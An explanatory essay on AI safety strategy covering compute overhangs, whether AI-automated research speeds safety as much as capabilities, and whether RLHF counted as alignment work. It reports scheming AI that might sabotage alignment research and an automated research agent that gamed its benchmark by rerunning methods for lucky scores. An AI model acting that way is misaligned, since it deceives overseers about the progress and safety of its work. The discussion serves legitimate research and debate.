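He valued late time more because governments and companies respond more strongly to a danger that is close, and because by then more people work on safety and can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones. He thought most of the safety community's existing work was no more than a tenth as valuable as work done nearer to catastrophe.

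Even so, by 2023 he considered further acceleration probably harmful, though less harmful than it looked. He thought that faster progress had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, in 2020. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, he reckoned, the world would have reached its 2023 level of AI by about 2018, but would have advanced more slowly from there and had longer to respond. Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but put it at GPT-2, a year earlier. It disagreed that large language models had been bound to dominate, and thought other kinds of AI might have been safer.

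Soares had already considered a similar argument in an imaginary conversation with a conscientious capabilities researcher. The researcher admits that few calendar years will remain once dangerous AI is close, but expects many more researcher-years because the best minds will finally take an interest. Soares doubted that the world would react so sensibly. Even if it did, he said, the extra people could finish only the work that can be done in parallel.

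His answer shows that Christiano's figure of two depends on how much safety research can be done in parallel. If ten times as many people work on safety near the end, a late year supplies ten times as much parallel research as an early one, but the same amount of serial time. For the 25-year pieces in Soares's model, late years are therefore worth the same as early years, and losing an early year to regain half a late one is a net loss of six months.

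Christiano also directly estimated how much harm safety work does by advancing capabilities. He put it at 1 to 10 per cent of the value of the safety work, and nearer 1 per cent after some corrections. One correction was that capabilities research causes less than 30 per cent of the progress towards advanced AI, with much of the rest coming from computing power, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people. He thought safety researchers who avoided 30 per cent of possible topics would lose much more than they gained, partly because they would crowd into the remaining topics. The estimate is a useful corrective to worrying about every side effect, but it assumes that enough safety progress can make up for lost time, which Soares denies.

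### How an overhang slows progress, and when it doesn't

Christiano's half-year comes from using up an overhang, such as spare chips or simple techniques that nobody has tried. If people use it up early, less is left for later, and progress then has to wait for slower work such as building data centres and training engineers.

Suppose that advanced AI requires 20 more points of progress. The field gains one point a year from new ideas and one from additional chips, so advanced AI is ten years away. A research group then finds ideas worth two points all at once, and AI looks a year more advanced. The effect on the arrival date depends on whether others would have found those ideas before advanced AI arrived, and on how investors react.

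| After the discovery | Advanced AI arrives in | Late time regained | Late time must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others would have found all the ideas anyway | 10 years | 1 year | as much as early time |
| Others would have found half of them | 9.5 years | 6 months | 2 times as much |
| Others would have found none of them | 9 years | none | no value is enough |
| Half, and chips add 10% more progress a year | 9.05 years | 17 days | 21 times as much |
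| Half, and chips add 20% more progress a year | 8.6 years | minus 4 months | no value is enough |

The last column gives the value at which the acceleration breaks even. Christiano's example is in the second row. The numbers are invented, but they show how easily his result changes. If the discovery impresses investors enough to raise the contribution from chips by a tenth, nearly all of the regained time disappears. If the contribution rises by a fifth, early progress compounds and AI arrives more than a year sooner.

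A commenter on the Conjecture essay wrote that using up an overhang is clearly good only if somebody was almost certain to use it up anyway and doing so early doesn't lead to extra spending or further discoveries. The commenter considered it clearly bad if using up the overhang is the only step left before dangerous AI.

There is little evidence about which row is realistic. A researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the history of technology for clues about AI, described preliminary work on past advances in AI and other fields. Large advances did not seem to change the rate of progress afterwards, which favours the third row over the second. But the data set was small, and nobody had done rigorous statistics on it.

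The two sides also disagreed about *chain-of-thought prompting*, in which a user gets a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture claimed that a small circle of enthusiasts knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and that this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano thought the delay had almost no effect, because the trick became popular as soon as models were good enough to benefit from it. He also asked what large gain had come from training models to reason this way. Reasoning models such as o1 have since made large gains from such training. The technique was therefore more important than Christiano suggested, but that doesn't show that publicizing it earlier would have produced those models sooner.

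### Ngo's objection

Ngo argues that people used overhangs to excuse speeding up almost everything. They picked an input to AI progress that they wanted to advance and assumed that another input would limit progress. One person defended better algorithms because chips were scarce, while others defended more investment or wider public awareness of AI's abilities. Ngo also mentions safety advocates who worked on American visas for AI researchers, and others who considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. He calls the result a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is whichever input people worried about safety haven't yet decided to speed up.

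In the table, all the regained time comes from inputs that keep to their own pace. Each excuse might be sound if only one person used it. But if different people speed up every input, each relying on the other inputs to stay slow, nothing is left to slow progress later.

The supply of chips was the most convincing limit on AI progress. Ngo recalls Sam Altman arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the danger from a stock of unused computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would add to that stock. Investment in AI accounted for 39 per cent of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, so the supply of hardware has responded to progress.

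Many safety researchers now also take seriously a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress takes off without any additional chips. If they are right, says Ngo, work meant to use up the hardware overhang has been directly bringing that singularity closer. He doesn't expect one himself, but he argues that people can't consistently believe in it and also rely on chips to slow progress.

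A commenter defended the older argument, saying everyone had always agreed that acceleration brings the takeoff closer, and the claim was that it also makes the takeoff slower. This can also be true of a software-only takeoff, because AI researchers that arrive earlier have fewer chips to run on. If the world's computing power doubles every year, a takeoff that begins three years sooner begins with an eighth of the hardware. Another commenter replied that the timing had been close to the worst possible, since spending on hardware will probably rise most steeply in the next two or three years, just when the takeoff seems most likely. Someone else thought that chip factories were already at full capacity, in which case more money would produce few extra chips soon.

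Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on *scalable oversight* (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check), found most of Christiano's reasons for his past work sound, but called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Ngo's criticism fits the general habit better than it fits Christiano, who used overhangs to argue that an acceleration did less harm than it seemed to, and didn't recommend acceleration for its own sake. Ngo doesn't claim to know that acceleration has been bad for the world, but he thinks calculations of this kind give people too much room to reach the answer they want.

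### With three years left instead of 26

Soares's 26 years was not a forecast, and even in 2022 he expected advanced AI sooner. Suppose somebody in December 2026 expects dangerous AI at the end of 2029. Research that began in 2022 and takes 25 years will finish in 2047, 18 years late. If a project brings AI forward by two years, the research will be 20 years late, still too late to help. Taken literally, the model no longer gives this person a reason to avoid small accelerations, though it does give them a reason to want a halt lasting decades or a much faster way to do the serial work.

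People who are unsure when AI will arrive should still expect some loss from having two fewer years, but a smaller one. If AI has only a 0.5 per cent chance of arriving in each of the two critical years, losing those years lowers the chance of finishing the long pieces by 1 percentage point rather than 8.

Shorter chains of work now matter more. Suppose researchers need six months to devise a safer training method and a year to train and study a large model with it, and governments then need another year to turn the results into rules that companies follow. The work would finish in June 2029, six months before the dangerous system arrives. No ordinary project would bring that system forward by six months. But Habryka's higher guess was that ChatGPT brought advanced AI 16 weeks closer, and two more events of that size would bring the system forward by 32 weeks, so it would arrive before companies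 were following the rules.

Christiano's exchange of early time for late time is also harder to defend if AI is close. Suppose the value of safety time rises at a constant yearly rate, reaching ten times its present level in ten years. If AI is ten years away, the last year is worth about eight times as much as the present one, so an acceleration breaks even if the world regains seven weeks of each year lost. If AI is three years away, the last year is worth 1.6 times as much, and the world has to regain 33 weeks. Others would also have less time to find the same ideas, so the world would regain less of the lost time. Christiano warned in 2023 that acceleration could do significant harm if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

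However, the value of time for safety work may depend more on capabilities than on the date. If that value rises tenfold in three years because the systems available for study improve that fast, the last year is worth 4.6 times as much as the present one, and regaining 11 weeks is enough. Regaining even 11 weeks would require investors not to respond to the early progress by buying many more chips.

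## Will AI-run research speed up safety as much as capabilities?

Someone who expects dangerous AI by the end of 2029 can't count on human researchers to finish much more safety work before then. AI systems might do that work instead, but they can also do capabilities research. As they take over more of the research, the balance between safety and capabilities progress depends increasingly on which kind AI does well.

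The invented field from earlier produces 100 units of capabilities and 5 of safety a year. A dangerous system arrives after 1,000 units of capabilities, and making it safe takes 100 units of safety. Suppose AI makes capabilities research *a* times as fast and safety research *b* times as fast. The system then arrives after 10/*a* years, by which time the field has produced

5*b* × 10/*a* = 50 × *b*/*a*

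units of safety. If AI doubles the speed of both, the system arrives in five years instead of ten and the field still has 50 units, which is a uniform advance within AI research. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research alone, the field has only 25. To reach 100, safety research has to speed up twice as much as capabilities research does. Somebody who makes AI better at research therefore moves the date, and also changes the mix unless *a* and *b* rise together.

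### What makes research easy to automate

Capabilities researchers can often tell quickly whether an idea worked by checking whether the new model predicts text better with the same computing power. AI agents can try hundreds of variations and keep whatever raises the score, and developers can use the same scores to train better AI researchers. Much safety research has no such score. A system that behaves well in every test may share its developers' aims, or it may be behaving well only until it has enough power to ignore them. Nobody can safely give it that power to find out which is true.

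Companies also have more to gain from automating capabilities research than safety research, and they have more published capabilities papers and code to train AI on. An AI that secretly pursues its own goals, which researchers call *scheming*, would have a particular reason to sabotage alignment work.

Capabilities researchers often have to wait for chips. An idea for improving pretraining may need a large experiment, and a thousand extra AI researchers would mostly lengthen the queue. Much safety research needs more labour and fewer chips than capabilities research does, so extra labour should help it more. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe alignment as having far more exciting directions than people to work on them. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

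### Cotton-Barratt on the cost of safety

In a 2024 piece on automation, Cotton-Barratt uses *safety tax* to mean the amount people must invest in safety, relative to capabilities, to stay safe. Unlike better solar panels, AI may help people do research and negotiate treaties, so the AI they build early can change the tax they face later. The tax rises if companies automate capabilities research before safety research, and falls if they do the reverse. AI that helps rivals reach agreements could also help them make the investment a high tax requires, provided they have that AI before the tax peaks.

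He expects the tax to peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. Systems about as clever as people would struggle to cause an existential catastrophe, because they would need an independent power base or an enormous stock of chips, and a system hiding inside an AI company would have to keep the staff from finding out. By the time strong superintelligence arrives, somewhat weaker systems should have worked out much of the theory and practice of aligning such systems, so the tax should have fallen again.

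The middle stage is also when safety and capabilities research are most likely to advance at different rates, because AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and mediocre at others. Before then, people get better at automating research only at human speed, so no field can pull very far ahead. Afterwards, AI can probably automate every field, and progress in each depends largely on how much computing power people give that field.

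Cotton-Barratt notes that this argument is symmetric, so safety could be the field that advances faster. He thinks capabilities research is more likely to do so, because it has better measures of success and because recognising a safe direction may take philosophical competence that capabilities research doesn't require. A commenter gave only a 30 to 40 per cent chance that even superintelligence would have enough of this competence by default, and pointed out that OpenAI's o1 did far better on questions with clearly right or wrong answers. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was partly thinking of a more modest skill, reasoning well about empirical questions whose answers nobody can yet check. He wasn't very confident in the overall picture and offered it mainly so that others could correct it.

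### Wehner's ranking of ten fields

In January 2026 Jan Wehner tried to forecast the order in which AI would speed up different fields of AI research tenfold. A short gap between fields could matter a lot. If AI sped up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 and safety research only in 2032, capabilities research would make 20 years of progress in those two years, while safety research would make two.

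Wehner chose five safety fields and five capabilities fields and rated each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is the most favourable to automation. He averaged his ratings with those of three AI chatbots, giving his own more weight, and then combined the factors, weighting each by how important he thought it was. The table gives the average ratings for each group, and the last column shows how much each factor contributes to the difference between the two groups.

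| Factor | Weight | Safety fields | Capabilities fields | Adds to capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 0.01 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 0.38 |
| Data to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.08 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 1.18 |
| Short of labour, not chips | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Little danger from scheming | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 0.34 |
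| Companies' incentives | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 | 1.24 |

Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, scored highest, at 7.35. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. Pretraining methods depend heavily on chips, so they scored only 5.37, below interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and *AI control*, which means getting useful work out of AI systems without having to trust them.

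The two heaviest factors, feedback and chips, nearly cancel out, so most of capabilities' lead of 1.24 comes from the lighter ones. Capabilities would still lead by 0.94 without the scheming factor, but by only 0.08 without feedback. The weight on chips would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to produce a tie. The ranking therefore holds under fairly large changes to most of the weights, but the ratings are guesses that Wehner made in about a week. The scores also have no unit of time, so the lead could mean two months or five years.

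The most substantial criticism in the comments was about long tasks. Once an AI can do most tasks that take a week, capabilities researchers need a week or more to find out whether the next version is better, unless they find a quicker substitute for the real test. Perplexity is such a substitute for pretraining, and researchers don't need one when they are only making an existing model cheaper to run. In other capabilities work, feedback may get worse just as AI takes over the research, while many safety researchers can still learn from tasks that take minutes or hours. This would reduce capabilities' advantage on the most important factor in the model.

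The same commenter thought Wehner should model futures with and without scheming AI separately, since safety might keep pace if AI isn't scheming. Wehner agreed that a better model would do this, and halved the weight on scheming. Another commenter suggested that the model should also consider whether large amounts of mediocre work are useful. Mediocre ideas for pretraining are worth little even in bulk, but many clumsy examples of an AI hiding a flaw in a program can help researchers learn to catch it.

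### Twice as fast at one company

Ten months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed the capabilities side, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

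The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

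If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have more than doubled the pace of researchers, because progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) If methods used to supply half of progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If they supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3.

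Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and chips for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, progress in methods is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments),

so if labour alone increases, it has to increase by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times. Allowing for the fact that researchers use up the easy ideas first, Cotra guesses tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

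In the same model, safety could keep pace if it depends less on chips. If the speed of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of labour, ten times the labour makes it about 3.2 times as fast. Suppose the speed of safety research is instead proportional to labour raised to the power 0.8. Ten times the labour then makes it 6.3 times as fast, so *b*/*a* is 2, the ratio the invented field needs. But if so much safety research requires human judgement that AI multiplies its labour only fourfold, it becomes 3.0 times as fast and falls slightly behind capabilities. The power of 0.8 is invented, and METR's estimate concerns only capabilities.

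METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up capabilities research further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats this as one of its two central conclusions, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. If the conclusion is right, *a* will probably keep rising, and *b* will have to rise too to keep pace with *a*.

### Ten failures with a score

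The most encouraging evidence about *b* comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers gave AI agents ten faults to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature and proposed and tested training methods, sharing results as they went. Each attempt had one chip and about 30 minutes of training, and the search could last 48 hours.

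Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score),

so a method that raised a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 had closed 75 per cent of the gap. They combined the results by a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the rest. A separate program disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

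The best methods reduced all ten faults, improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the capabilities check could miss a drop of more than ten points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, so some of the safety gains may have come with a loss of capability.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of the relevant faults each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky results.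 Still, starting the agents from a human idea gave no better results than letting them choose their own direction, and an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. In about 60 hours, Sonnet brought the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is a small instance of a model helping to align its successor, which "alignment escape velocity" would require.

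Harder faults may show up only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see one reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A more determined agent could also manipulate the tests. Their agent cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

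### Research that nobody can score

Safety research involves choosing which ideas to test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether AI could do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers had scored higher 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other human researchers.

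With 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way, so 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from chance. The test also measures agreement with people who may be wrong, though for many safety proposals there is nothing better to compare with. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models at general agentic tasks.

AI does much better at a related skill in capabilities research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI wrote the code. The best model matched the best human expert while using computing power 2.3 times as efficiently (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). TasteVal isn't a fair comparison with TASTE, because its problems were set in advance and each experiment returned a score. A model that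 judged proposals for new capabilities research might do as badly as Fable 5 did on safety.

How fast this skill is improving depends on the measure. Sherburn found that the leading models' efficiency in using computing power has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores on the problems have doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

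Wehner warns that a scheming AI might deliberately do poor research, but honest mistakes could be just as serious. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new system is safe, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the research. Developers soon notice when a method for training models faster doesn't work, but they may not notice that a safety argument is wrong until after they have relied on it. A company could then believe it had made 20 units of safety progress in a year when it had made only five.

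The studies suggest that AI's advantage depends more on whether a problem has a score than on whether it belongs to safety or capabilities. Capabilities research has more problems with scores, so *b*/*a* is probably below 1 at present, but none of the studies measures this ratio. METR estimated the pace of capabilities research at one company, mostly on tasks with clear answers. Chen and colleagues compared finished methods, not how much faster safety research as a whole was moving. TASTE covers one step in the research. Calculating the ratio would require measuring a year's progress in both kinds of work before and after AI began contributing, and safety researchers have no agreed unit of progress.

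### Earlier access and more chips

Wehner proposed that a company use each new model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. The benefit depends on how much better each model is than the last. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and each one makes research 20 per cent faster. With a one-month head start, safety researchers work 20 per cent faster for one month in six, which raises their average speed by about 3 per cent. In the invented field, that increases the safety work finished in time from 50 units to less than 52. If each model tripled the speed of research, the same one-month head start would increase it to 67.

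Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait could provide a shorter head start of this kind if the company's safety researchers used the model during those days.

Wehner also wanted companies to commit a fixed share of their computing power to automated safety research, which could have a much larger effect. Chips run the AI researchers as well as their experiments, so even work that needs few experiments now benefits from more chips. If a company raised safety's share from 5 to 20 per cent, safety researchers could run four times as many agents and experiments, while capabilities researchers would lose about a sixth of theirs. Safety research would speed up less than fourfold, because agents duplicate one another's work, some steps must follow others, and people still have to check the results. But it would gain on capabilities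 even if it sped up only a little. Researchers outside the companies start with much less computing power. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their own models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

Outsiders can still prepare work for AI to do. Wehner suggests that they write detailed research proposals, make datasets easier for agents to use, and build software that they can plug each new model into. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) wants more benchmarks for safety research, because companies are already automating capabilities tasks that have a numerical result. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, but they would have more time to do so. Some of this work would also help capabilities because, as Wehner acknowledges, software that runs safety experiments automatically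 can often run other experiments.

Early access is also risky, because a company knows least about whether it can trust a model in the first weeks after training. If the model is scheming, alignment research is the work it has most reason to sabotage, so researchers with early access would do best to start it on problems where they can check the answers independently.

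## Can AI work be sorted into safety and capabilities at all?

The examples so far counted safety and capabilities in separate units, which assumes that someone can always tell how much of each a project produced. Ngo's 2026 essay *What just happened?* argues that the two have become so entangled at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that the label "alignment research" no longer shows whether the work does any good.

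Sam Marks of Anthropic, one of the people Ngo hoped to persuade, agrees that there is no natural boundary between safety and capabilities, since anyone studying one soon runs into questions about the other. But he concludes that researchers shouldn't avoid capabilities questions, while Ngo concludes that nobody should trust the label.

### From alignment proposals to ChatGPT

Around 2018, alignment researchers were discussing several ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. In *debate*, proposed by Geoffrey Irving, AI systems argue with each other and a person judges. Christiano proposed *iterated amplification*, which combines many systems that have learned to imitate people into a more capable one. According to Ngo, however, these researchers built RLHF, first for simple agents in toy environments and then for language models. The work culminated in InstructGPT,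 a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ngo thinks a far-sighted engineer who cared only about capabilities would have done very little of this work differently.

Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was pushing for larger language models, partly on the grounds that they would help alignment research. Ngo cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which reports Amodei saying in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to discuss human values meaningfully with people. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company and Irving supported it. Irving later recalled that the team had struggled to get its models to obey instructions and then decided to make them stronger.

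In 2021 John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let GPT models browse the internet. Ngo, who joined OpenAI that year, remembers him justifying the project on alignment grounds, roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Someone who was on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and as Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

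The same thing happened at the other two companies. Irving moved to DeepMind, where in 2020 he helped start its first large language model, Gopher. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind presented Sparrow as an advance in alignment, and Ngo considers it important for the later Gemini models. Anthropic's first paper described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way of tackling alignment directly. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed to align, so Anthropic had to invent the product first.

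Ngo thinks the term "harmless" also broadened the label. Anthropic's early examples of harm included gender bias and insulting language about mental illness, which he regards as matters of ideology or brand protection. Preventing such harms has little to do with whether people can control a superhuman AI, though many people would call it a legitimate part of safety.

Much of Ngo's account relies on memory and on guesses about other people's motives. He has already withdrawn his criticism that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how language models improve with size, after commenters pointed out that OpenAI had held it back for about six months. The order of the projects is easier to establish than the reasons for them. It shows that people who described their work as alignment built much of what went into modern chatbots, but not that they were insincere.

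### Why Christiano built the simple version first

Christiano read these events differently in his 2023 defence of RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to take highly rated actions. He expected this to run into trouble eventually, because people can't foresee every consequence and a model might behave well until it can do irreversible harm.

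Amplification and debate were possible remedies, but both require a model to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that people would start thinking about what might go wrong next. It is hard to interest anyone in an exotic failure of RLHF if nobody has built RLHF and models are still failing in more ordinary ways.

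Marks adds that if researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the arguing helped or the model had just benefited from human ratings, as it would have with RLHF.

Ngo replies that the next step mostly never happened. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on supervision at OpenAI, and says neither went well. Anthropic gave more and more of the rating work to AI systems. Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models much smaller than the largest GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100 in model size. Most of the research meant to build on RLHF therefore had to wait for stronger models, and by then someone else would probably have developed RLHF. Christiano considered this the most compelling argument that his work had made little difference.

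Yet one RLHF paper impressed Yudkowsky, who is hard to please on this subject. The researchers trained models to summarise text and measured how far they could push the training before the method broke down. Yudkowsky was happy that they had expected it to break and had checked. When a commenter brought this up, Ngo said it moved him somewhat toward thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight. The research helped make a product possible and also measured one of its dangers, so calling it only safety or only capabilities work would leave out part of what it did.

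### Did RLHF matter much?

Christiano believes that training on good example dialogues would have produced nearly the same chatbot. If so, RLHF added little to capabilities, and "alignment" describes it fairly well. Ngo's main evidence against this comes from InstructGPT. OpenAI reported that the people it employed to compare answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger, with 175 billion.

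The significance of this comparison depends on how OpenAI had trained the larger model. The sentence Ngo quotes describes it only as "a 175B GPT‑3 model", and he adds in brackets that it had received supervised training. If he is right, the comparison is strong evidence against Christiano's view. If the model had only been pretrained, the comparison shows only that training a model to follow instructions helps, which Christiano never denied. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, also noted that the small model had probably learned to please the labelers in particular, since it was trained on their preferences. Ngo found this plausible but didn't think it changed his point much.

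Christiano relied on comparisons between two later OpenAI models, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, which suggested that RLHF had a real but modest effect. One critic answered that average scores on ordinary tasks may be a poor guide to how a chatbot handles users who try to make it misbehave, which companies worry about a great deal. A better test, which neither side cited, would let new users, including some hostile ones, try the same underlying model with each kind of training in the same chat window.

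### Two meanings of "capability"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "capabilities." *When is AI safety research harmful* distinguishes what an AI system can do from people's ability to get what they want by using it. A model fresh from pretraining may have all the knowledge it needs to answer a question but respond with five more questions. RLHF can get it to answer, which makes it far more useful even though it may not know anything new.

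Christiano said that RLHF doesn't appear to increase the kind of capabilities directly relevant to risk, but he accepted that it has an indirect effect by making AI more useful. Useful AI attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the next, more capable model. So even with clear definitions of safety and capabilities, we can't put RLHF entirely in one category.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) treats this overlap as an opportunity. An *alignment tax* is much the same as Cotton-Barratt's safety tax, but also counts lost performance. The tax is negative if alignment improves the system's performance. Among the article's examples is Anthropic's 2022 report that its alignment training improved the abilities of large models, although models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse. Companies don't need persuading to use a technique with a negative tax. The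 best imaginable technique would eliminate existential risk and improve performance so much that nobody could compete without it.

One commenter objected that the tax can be negative for today's products even if safe superhuman AI is much harder to build than the dangerous kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RLHF makes a chatbot 20 per cent more useful, while a safe superhuman system would take five years longer to build than an unsafe one. The gain in usefulness is a reason to use RLHF, but it doesn't shorten the five years. The article's authors accepted the distinction. Another commenter pointed out that RLHF also teaches models to refuse some requests, which many users experience as a loss.

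The article also reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 per cent disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. About 65 per cent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The researchers had expected their colleagues to be considerably more hostile to capabilities work.

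The 70 per cent figure is weaker support for mixed projects than it seems. Almost any useful research could advance capabilities, so even someone who demanded a hundred units of safety for every unit of capabilities would reject a complete ban. The survey shows that most of these researchers didn't want to separate safety and capabilities entirely, but it didn't measure how much capabilities progress they would accept, which is the question the differential test is meant to settle.

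### Should anyone make AI better at philosophy?

By 2026 the debate had shifted from chatbots to AI that could do alignment research. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) start from the problem that much work on AI risk has no practical way of checking its answers. They call the skill this work requires *conceptual reasoning*, which means relying on argument when there is little evidence and no proof, as philosophy and AI strategy both must. They suggest selectively improving AI's conceptual reasoning so that AI can help reduce risks before more dangerous capabilities arrive.

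Their index combines three benchmarks. The largest contains 560 short texts, each taking a position, and 1,461 arguments against them. A model rates the arguments, and Epoch AI reports how closely the model's ratings correlate with those of experts. A second benchmark has 407 questions on decision theory, many about situations in which someone can predict what the model will do. The third checks that a model is consistent, for instance that it doesn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.

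A forum writer argued against trying to improve these skills selectively, because AI systems are poor at alignment research and capabilities research for much the same reasons. They judge evidence badly, struggle with messy concepts and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. Asking a model to think step by step, which once looked like a narrow trick, worked on many kinds of problem and helped lead to reasoning models. The writer also doubted that skill was the main obstacle, because people need to know they can trust an AI before they hand alignment research over to it, and making it a better philosopher doesn't show whether they can.

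A researcher who had worked on a dataset of decision theory questions replied that training on a narrow task usually doesn't improve much else. Capabilities researchers had often said that a philosophy dataset was too unlike the tasks their customers cared about to help with them. The researcher compared this to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. The model could get much better at debating ethics in Ainu without noticeably improving at ethical debate in general.

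In a stranger example, Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 sometimes reasoned that an action was better "because 0>1" when working on decision theory problems. The researcher couldn't remember them making such mistakes in other contexts. The models could evidently do the arithmetic but didn't apply it when the subject was philosophical. A small amount of training might fix this without teaching them any arithmetic that would help them build better AI.

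Another part of the reply was that companies already put enormous effort into making AI good at AI research, so a small group working on general reasoning would add little. Companies can also train models directly on problems with checkable answers, for example by generating a billion attempts at a mathematics problem and rewarding the one that succeeds by a clever new route. Nobody can reliably pick out that attempt in philosophy, so philosophical training would be a roundabout way to make a model more creative at capabilities research.

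The forum writer thought this defence might also undermine the case for the safety group's own work. If companies have already found all the easy improvements in reasoning, it is odd that a small safety group expects to find more. The answer was that conceptual reasoning is a neglected area where something as simple as better prompting can produce large gains. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found that simple extra training made models better at evaluating conceptual arguments, which offers some support for this answer.

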